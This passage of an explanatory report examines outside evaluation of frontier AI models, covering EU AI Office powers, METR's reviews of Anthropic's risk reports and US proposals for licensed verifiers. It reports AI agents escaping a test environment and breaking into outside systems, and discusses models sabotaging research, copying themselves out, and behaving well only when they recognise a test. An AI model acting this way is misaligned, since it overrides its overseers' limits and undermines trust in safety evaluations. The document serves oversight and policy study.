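The first exception applies when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the company has already found acceptable. This is sensible for a minor update, but the company runs the comparison itself. The second applies when the company searches early enough and cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it also decides how much to allow. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so companies may need this exception quite often.

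Evaluators also need enough access to find problems. The Code calls for "appropriate" access, information and time. To define appropriate access, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels and matches each to a phrase that the Code uses to explain "appropriate".

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Phrase in the Code | When it might suit |
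|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: ask questions and read the answers | Minimal | "Best practice" | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: see some internal values and retrain the model on chosen data | Substantial | "State of the art" | Large gains in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: examine and alter the model's internal workings | Comprehensive | "More innovative" | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

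Each level of access can reveal dangers that the one below it misses. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A black-box evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999^1000). A grey-box evaluator can calculate the chance of that exact answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Retraining a model can also bring out abilities that its refusals normally hide. With white-box access, evaluators can look for signs of deception inside the model as well as in its answers.

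The levels also differ in how much information the evaluator receives. At the lowest level, an evaluator may get little more than a statement that the company's own tests agree with the evaluator's. OpenAI gave an assurance of this kind to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. At the highest level, AL3, the evaluator sees the company's full test reports, including its methods and thresholds. Charnock and colleagues note that this information could reveal badly set thresholds. An evaluator at AL3 could therefore criticise the company's standard as well as apply it, although nothing in the Code requires the company to accept the criticism.

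The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun failed ones, so they tend to find only obvious problems.

Companies have some good reasons to limit access. An evaluator with grey-box access may be able to work out details of a model's design, and one with white-box access could in extreme cases help somebody copy the model. Longer evaluations take staff time and can delay a release. If the company changes the model in the meantime, the evaluator will have tested a different version from the one customers get. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage the security risks by keeping the model on their own computers and controlling what evaluators can do there.

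Their proposal also shows how hard it is to avoid relying on industry practice. They based the levels partly on a survey of what companies already offer, and "best practice" meant the lowest of the three access levels. If the AI Office adopted that reading, companies that rarely gave evaluators more than black-box access would help keep the minimum low. Requiring AL2 for any large gain in capability would set a higher minimum, but somebody would still have to decide which gains were large.

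### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and information from a provider. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model and its source code. A Commission spokesperson says in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) that the Office can also require a company to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

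The maximum fine for a provider is 3% of its annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, which its lawyers would probably take seriously even if they would ignore a $1 million fine in California.

In an evaluation by the AI Office, the company would not control the method or the evidence, and the AI Office would judge the result. There would still be no fixed pass mark, because neither the Act nor the Code defines how much help with a weapon is too much. But the AI Office could decide that a company's own limit is too lax, which is not part of an Illinois auditor's task. The European arrangement is therefore less circular than the American ones if the AI Office is willing and able to disagree with companies.

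It is not yet clear that the AI Office can judge whether the risk tiers are strict enough. In November 2026 several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in a letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about matters such as computing power and evaluation results. This would improve the evidence, but to judge the tiers the AI Office would also need specialists who can argue with the companies' own experts about biology and cyberattacks.

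### First use of the powers

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not say which companies received the demands.

In October the Commission took up two incidents from the summer. AI agents from OpenAI had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the AI Office sent both companies formal requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered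 "external evaluation", among other things. The Commission later asked for more detail, and Uuk relays that it wanted to know how the companies had changed their risk assessments and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

If OpenAI's risk assessment had rated such an escape as very unlikely, the break-in would give the AI Office a concrete reason to question the assessment's method.

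As of December 6, 2026, the Commission had imposed no fines over these incidents and said it had only sent requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to formally investigate both companies, possibly starting in December or January.

The investigations may depend on whether the Act's exemption for research covers the two incidents, which both happened during testing. Legal experts doubt that the rules apply, but people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption does cover them, the AI Office might be unable to penalise a company whose model broke into another company's computers before its release, even though it could penalise a company for poorly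 assessing a model that it sells.

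## Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

If the EU's AI Office wants to challenge a developer's risk assessment, its staff will have to read the company's argument and decide whether to believe it. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, already does this at Anthropic's invitation. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it published reviews of all or part of five *risk reports*, in which Anthropic argues that the risk from its current models is at a stated level.

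| METR's review | What METR saw | Anthropic's rating of the risk | METR's view of the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Unredacted report, internal material, staff interviews | Very low, not negligible | Mostly adequate |
| March 2026, sabotage | Unredacted report and other non-public material | Very low, not negligible | Several weak subclaims |
| May 2026, automated research | Report and non-public material | Very low | Inadequate |
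| October 20, 2026, misalignment | Internal report only | Low | Not enough to rule out misalignment with confidence |
| November 5, 2026, automated research | Private report and extensive internal data | Low | A warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |

METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in all five reviews, though it often criticized the reasoning. The reviews are adequacy assessments, since METR asks whether the evidence supports the conclusion and can add its own evidence. But Anthropic wrote the thresholds and chose the claims that METR reviewed.

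### Claims, evidence and conclusion

Anthropic published its first risk report partly as practice for obligations that might later arise under the Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) considered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might commit *sabotage*, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

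Anthropic described nine pathways to catastrophe. In one, a model sabotages safety research; in another, it copies itself out of the company's computers; in a third, it distorts decisions inside a major government. For each pathway, Anthropic listed the factors that made it less likely and estimated their strength.

The whole argument rested on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of independent work, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. The evidence included capability tests, an alignment audit and the behaviour of models already in use. The claims partly support each other, because a model with bad goals can do little harm if it is too unreliable to carry out a plan.

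By August 2026 the reports had grown to 186 pages. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims, many with subclaims. One is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally and has gone unnoticed by Anthropic is "very unlikely". The report gives four arguments for this claim, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way Anthropic trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests. On its own, each supports only the conclusion that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

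Four moderate arguments add up to a strong one only if they are sufficiently independent. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% suspicion of hidden misalignment, and each argument alone would divide the odds by 3. If the four are independent, together they divide the odds by 81, which leaves a probability of about 0.3%. If all four would fail for the same reason, they amount to one argument, and the probability is still 7.7%. They could all fail, for example, if the models behave well whenever they recognise a test, a possibility Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment.

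Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment, so one of the reviewers was a product of the company under review.

### The pilot review

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review and sample data from its alignment tests, and let METR interview key employees. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions on which the report's argument depended. For instance, it asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

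For each claim, METR separately rated the reasoning, the evidence and its own agreement, so readers can see where it accepted a conclusion but not the whole case for it. METR agreed with the overall claim that risk was very low. It found at least one significant problem with the reasoning and one with the evidence, but none serious enough to change the result. Its main disagreement was over whether Anthropic's tests would have revealed some kinds of misaligned reasoning. It still thought such reasoning unlikely, based on earlier models and Opus 4's limitations.

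Anthropic revised its report in response to METR's comments. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, and the published version lists 9 and 3. The revisions probably improved the report, but because the published review covered the revised version, readers learned less about the quality of the original. In its next two reviews, METR published separate assessments of the original and revised reports, and recommended that people read the assessment of the original.

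Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on what Anthropic had cut from the report. The cuts were small and mostly concerned how Anthropic trained its models. METR considered them reasonable. It asked for a summary of one important passage, and Anthropic added one.

METR had much less information for assessing the pass mark. It agrees in its summary that the risk is "low" and in its detailed conclusions that the risk is "very low". Neither phrase has a number attached, so nobody can say whether the difference matters. The August 2026 report has the same problem. In it, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", which could mean a risk twice as large or a hundred times as large.

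### Agreement on other grounds

In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it thought several subclaims were weak without more analysis and experiments, and it worried that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the alignment results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the alignment tests had missed.

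METR based some of its confidence on evidence from outside Anthropic's argument. It had estimated Opus 4.6's *time horizon*, the length of software task the model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It also had early results from its own unpublished tests. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new feats.

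Public use is a useful outside check because Anthropic did not control what the public would find, though it reveals a model's abilities much better than its risk of causing a catastrophe. If Opus 4.6 had been able to do something spectacular, one of its many users would probably have shown it off. But a model with a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe would have a 99.9% chance of going six weeks without causing one. The evidence also arrives after release, too late to help a company decide whether to release the model.

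METR's May 2026 review was more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field. METR said the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this, and that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone.

Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, coarse questions and poor framing, and its own earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

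A small survey can miss a minority view. Suppose a company asks 15 employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and none says yes. If one in ten of all its employees believed the model could, a random sample of 15 would still include none of them about 21% of the time (0.9^15). If one of the 15 "no" answers is actually a blank, the evidence is weaker still.

METR's second objection was that Anthropic had concentrated on whether a model could automate research completely, although AI could speed up research a great deal before then. This objection became more important later in the year.

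METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests since the release suggested that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one. But the main finding of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, even in the version that took account of Anthropic's planned revisions, was that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

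The review of October 20, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had a narrower basis. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their own review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

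An argument from limited capabilities gets weaker with each new model. If Anthropic's next model were much more capable and everything else stayed the same, METR would lose its main reason for agreeing.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they made minor changes in response to its comments but kept all their conclusions. This is good evidence that Anthropic did not suppress criticism here. A veto would still make a longer series of reviews hard to interpret, because readers would see only the reviews Anthropic allowed.

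### The threshold for automated research

An AI that speeds up AI research could help build its successor, which could speed up research further. Safety work and regulation might then fall behind. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has therefore included thresholds for AI's ability to do this research. In 2025, one threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and a higher one concerned a dramatic acceleration in progress.

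Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons between the February and August 2026 reports, and disclosed both changes in the August report. An update can make a threshold clearer or stricter, and Anthropic had reason to reconsider the AI research threshold after METR's criticism in May. But the company wrote that threshold, changed it, and then judged its own models against the new version.

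That judgement was also getting harder to make. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for cybersecurity readers, points out that the company's best tests of research tasks had *saturated*, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the tests to tell them apart.

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than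 "less than two".

The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but omitted how close and how uncertain that estimate was. Nobody outside the company would have known this if an outsider had not read the private report.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arises. But if the company recognises months late that its models have crossed it, it has less time to prepare.

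Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, went further in a separate essay. She wrote that, on her reading of Anthropic's policy and her colleagues' findings, the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Those findings came from a larger investigation, which METR published on the same day as the review. Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Their main statistical analysis, which used a composite of many benchmarks, gave 1.9 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks were.

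AP (2026) reported the result as development "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, which fairly summarizes the central estimate. That estimate does not establish whether the July models had crossed a twofold threshold, because it describes October and its range extends well above and below two.

The wording of such a threshold can also decide whether it has been reached. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in speed by October, and that the rest came from other causes such as hiring. If progress had exactly doubled, AI's own contribution would then be a factor of about 1.8. That would meet a threshold of two that counted all progress, but not one that counted only AI's contribution. The choice of starting period also matters, since a slow period before October 2025 would make later progress look faster. Anthropic made these choices because it wrote the threshold.

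### Evidence that readers cannot see

METR had more access for its November work than it had expected. From August 12 to October 29, Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers, though the company could decline individual requests. METR did not test the unreleased models or ask to.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published. METR could say whether Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard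 to describe without revealing what they covered.

Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how one laboratory doubled its speed would help its competitors, and faster competitors would add to the risk METR was studying. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, so readers cannot tell how much of the missing material it withheld for safety. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

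Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. So another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same material. METR acknowledges that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

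Cotra (2026) had argued against this kind of reliance in September, writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control, and that companies' public claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, outside scientists could help write shared standards, and everyone could see which evaluators were good.

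Mowshowitz endorses a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. Legislators could then have their own experts examine the evidence without publishing it for competitors to see.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that a team from METR had begun working with employee-like access. It explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety and wanted evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has company equipment and workspace. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

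The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) describes the terms of METR's access in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR has roughly the same tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic gave up the right to veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

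These terms are better than those of October 20, which gave Anthropic a veto, and narrower than those of November 5, which let it redact anything non-public. But a category such as model design could still cover much of what matters in a study of research speed.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

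| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Six weeks | Four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | A handful of models, selected evaluations, past transcripts and safety documents | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
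| Other limits on publication | No veto | No results about models used only inside OpenAI | Statements by staff need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |

Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the arrangement.

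Transluce's task is the most directly relevant to circularity, because an outsider will assess the developer's method as well as its results. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests and judge how well they capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. OpenAI takes no part in writing the conclusions, but it must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

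The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, because a company's most capable systems are often unreleased. Transluce will still give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, although the committee belongs to the same organisation.

The other two arrangements are with METR and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, where a model learns from rewards. METR will set its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. He welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge.

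### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026) answers no to the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. In the essay, dated September 16, Gyges replies that bank supervisors work for the government and have legal powers, while METR can stay only as long as Anthropic lets it.

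Gyges also doubts that METR's staff are detached enough to judge Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of them have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. It accepts no cash from AI companies for its work, but it does accept free use of their models, which would otherwise be very expensive. It also received $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organisation. Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, funded that programme. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but concedes that this is impossible to prove. METR is also much smaller than Anthropic, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands.

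METR's published findings count against the simplest version of this criticism, because an evaluator that only wanted to please its host would not have published them. In May, four months before the essay, METR said publicly that Anthropic had miscounted a survey and that its evidence did not support its conclusion. In the autumn METR called another argument far from adequate, and then said that the company had plausibly missed its own warning threshold.

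However, social ties are unlikely to affect every kind of finding equally. METR would have embarrassed itself by ignoring a factual error such as a miscounted answer. Sympathy could more easily sway a judgement, such as whether a risk is "low", without anyone noticing, and METR agreed with Anthropic on that question all five times. An impartial reviewer might well have done the same, since the models may really have posed little risk. The published record is consistent with both explanations, and the November redactions removed much of the evidence that could help an outsider choose between them.

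A more practical problem is that six people cannot follow everything thousands of employees do, though they can investigate a few important questions well, as METR did with research speed. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch, according to EconoTimes, that evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat matter alongside access.

More staff and fewer social ties to Anthropic would make METR's judgements easier to trust, but would not change the thresholds. Even an examiner with no connection to Anthropic would have had to decide whether 1.97 was close enough to the threshold of two, and Anthropic could still have changed that threshold.

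## Proposals for outside evaluators

METR reads Anthropic's risk reports because Anthropic invites it to, and most outside evaluation works this way. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a developer either invites an evaluator or pays for one, and controls the terms in both cases. Several American proposals from 2026 would formalize outside evaluation through licences, an industry body or a federal agency. They differ in whether the evaluator would use its own test and pass mark or only apply the developer's.

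### Licensed verifiers

An *independent verification organisation* (IVO) would be a private body with a government licence to assess AI. Early in 2026, Virginia considered creating such licences. Under the original bill, summarised in LegiList's *SB 384* (2026), IVOs would have checked whether AI models followed "standards reflecting best practices" for preventing injury and property damage. Best practices are usually what leading companies already do, so developers could have shaped such a standard without writing it.

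The Virginia General Assembly reduced *SB 384* (2026) to a study, which became law in April. It directs a legislative commission to determine whether a scheme for independent verification organisations (IVOs) is feasible. The commission must examine existing standards for reducing AI risk and how people judge their effectiveness. If it recommends a scheme, it must also consider whether a state agency could license the organisations. Its report was due on November 1, 2026.

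In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act for comment on June 4. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that developers would not need government approval before releasing a model. IVOs would audit whether a company followed its own safety framework and also assess whether its measures against risk were adequate.

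*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that on July 23, seven weeks after releasing the 269-page draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its core, the rules on frontier AI, as the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to committee the same day, and it was still there in September.

### Two reviews in the FRONTIER Act

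The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out two separate reviews of catastrophic risk, which the bill defines in nearly the same way as California does. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the detailed rules.

| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years |
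| Reviewer | A third party with no financial interest in the company | A licensed IVO |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |
| Standard | The company's own framework | A pass mark in the bill |
| Who proposes the method | The auditor, following accepted practice | The IVO, subject to the Under Secretary's approval |

The compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois. It only adds an outside party to read the developer's criteria, while the assessment replaces them. Linnet, the imaginary developer with the vague framework, could pass the compliance audit too. But an IVO could report that Linnet's framework was inadequate, and could run the same weapons tests on the models of both Linnet and its rival Kestrel. The Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could rule out wording as vague as Linnet's.

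To get a licence, an organisation submits a plan containing the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use. The Under Secretary may grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. An IVO loses its licence if its methods become obsolete. It can also lose the licence if models it verified fall short of the pass mark, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to act on its advice.

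### Benefits against catastrophic risk

A developer meets the bill's standard if its safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. No company wrote this standard, but it is very broad and leaves much to the assessor's judgment, as a calculation with invented figures shows.

Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $100 billion of benefits a year and thinks a catastrophe involving the model would cost $2 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 5% a year, because 5% of $2 trillion is $100 billion. Another IVO that puts the benefits at $40 billion would fail the same model if the chance were above 2%. Neither IVO would have made an obvious mistake, since nobody has a reliable method for forecasting the benefits or the risk.

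The standard also becomes looser as models become more useful. If the developer's next model brings twice the benefits, it can carry a 10% chance of the same catastrophe and still pass. Read literally, the standard also would not require a cheap safeguard that cut the risk from 4% to 1%, because the model already passes at 4%. The Under Secretary could address some of these problems by regulation, for example by limiting which benefits count. Without such limits, a developer would have good reason to give the IVO generous forecasts of its model's benefits to medicine or economic growth.

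The developer also chooses which licensed IVO to hire. If the Under Secretary has approved one IVO's plan for eight weeks of testing and another's for three, a developer in a hurry will prefer the shorter one. Over time, this could lead IVOs to bring their plans closer to the minimum the Under Secretary will accept. The bill partly guards against this by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to check an earlier finding. It also requires a yearly report to Congress on the market for IVOs and threats to their independence.

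Another provision protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries that result from an IVO's wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations might do this work, since a single lawsuit could bankrupt them. But the threat of being sued is also one reason professional assessors are careful.

### What happens when a model fails

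A developer that refuses to hire an IVO, denies it access or does not answer its reports faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. Each day counts as a separate violation, so 90 days of refusal could lead to fines of up to $90 million. Failing the assessment is not one of these violations, though the Under Secretary's regulations could require corrective action in some circumstances.

The stronger power applies to emergencies. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A model whose risks outweighed its benefits but were not imminent could apparently stay on sale while the company and the IVO discussed improvements. How often this happened would depend on how the Secretary interpreted the bill's definition of an imminent risk as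 "present or impending", because "present" could cover many risks.

Even so, the FRONTIER Act would go further than any of the state laws. It would move the choice of method and pass mark away from the developer and give a public official a way to stop the most dangerous projects.

### An industry body or a federal agency

On July 14, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different arrangement, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. The brokerage industry funds FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it.

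Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that developers would at first share their models with the new body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is about as long as the 20 business days the EU's code of practice suggests for most evaluations, though "up to" allows much less. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) adds that the body would create its own benchmarks for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity.

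Common benchmarks would take the choice of method away from the developer. Kestrel and Linnet would have to take the same test, and their customers could compare the scores. But unless the body also set a pass mark, each company would still decide for itself what score was too high.

The companies would also have some collective influence over the tests, because they would pay for the body and employ many of the people qualified to write them. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, describe this as an existing tension. The companies that build and sell AI play a large part in designing its evaluations, which serve as marketing as well as evidence for or against regulation. Policymakers then refer to these evaluations as if they were standards, a word that implies agreement among many parties.

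Federal oversight could limit this influence. FINRA generally needs the SEC's approval to change its rules, so brokers cannot loosen them on their own. An AI body would need a supervisor with similar power and enough expertise to notice when a benchmark had become too easy.

Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of 2026. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, cite a July Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Under the main measures in the White House accord that followed in September, each company hires its own auditor.

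In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared the government agency Dario Amodei wanted to the Federal Aviation Administration. The agency could block a model's release from its first day of operation, so the developer would not have the final decision. Hassabis would begin with voluntary cooperation instead.

An agency with the power to block releases would still have the problem of circularity if it relied on each developer's thresholds to decide when to use that power, because it would mostly stop companies that broke their own rules. The body Hassabis proposes would have its own tests but, at first, no power over a company that declined to take them. Combining the two proposals would cover more of the five choices than either does alone.

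### Conditions for independence

Under any of these plans, the evaluators would need to be independent of the companies they assess. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI, has tried to define this independence in an open letter with more than 100 signatories, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum calls on every frontier developer to bring in outside evaluators. Under its conditions, no developer should own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on what it finds, and the evaluator should have full editorial control.

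The letter also asks companies to admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. This could help with circularity as well as bias. If two competent evaluators applied their own criteria to the same model and reached different verdicts, readers would learn how much the verdict depended on the criteria.

The forum's longer document, AEF-1, is about 19 pages long. It lists minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. The conditions include that the developer had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator disclosed its potential conflicts of interest. One checklist item is whether any staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

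The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman has criticised the forum in two blog posts. The first, on November 28, concerned its members' ties to the AI industry, and people involved in the forum replied by referring him to AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), posted in response on December 3, argues that AEF-1 has serious gaps.

Bak-Coleman's clearest example is the question about employment, which covers only current jobs. An evaluator who left the developer a month earlier, or who is considering a job offer from it, could truthfully answer no. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman says that METR's recent assessment of Anthropic recorded a "no" even though one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. He links to METR's own disclosures, so METR appears to have told readers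 more than the checklist required. This weakens the case against METR, but a less open evaluator could have said nothing, which supports the case against the checklist.

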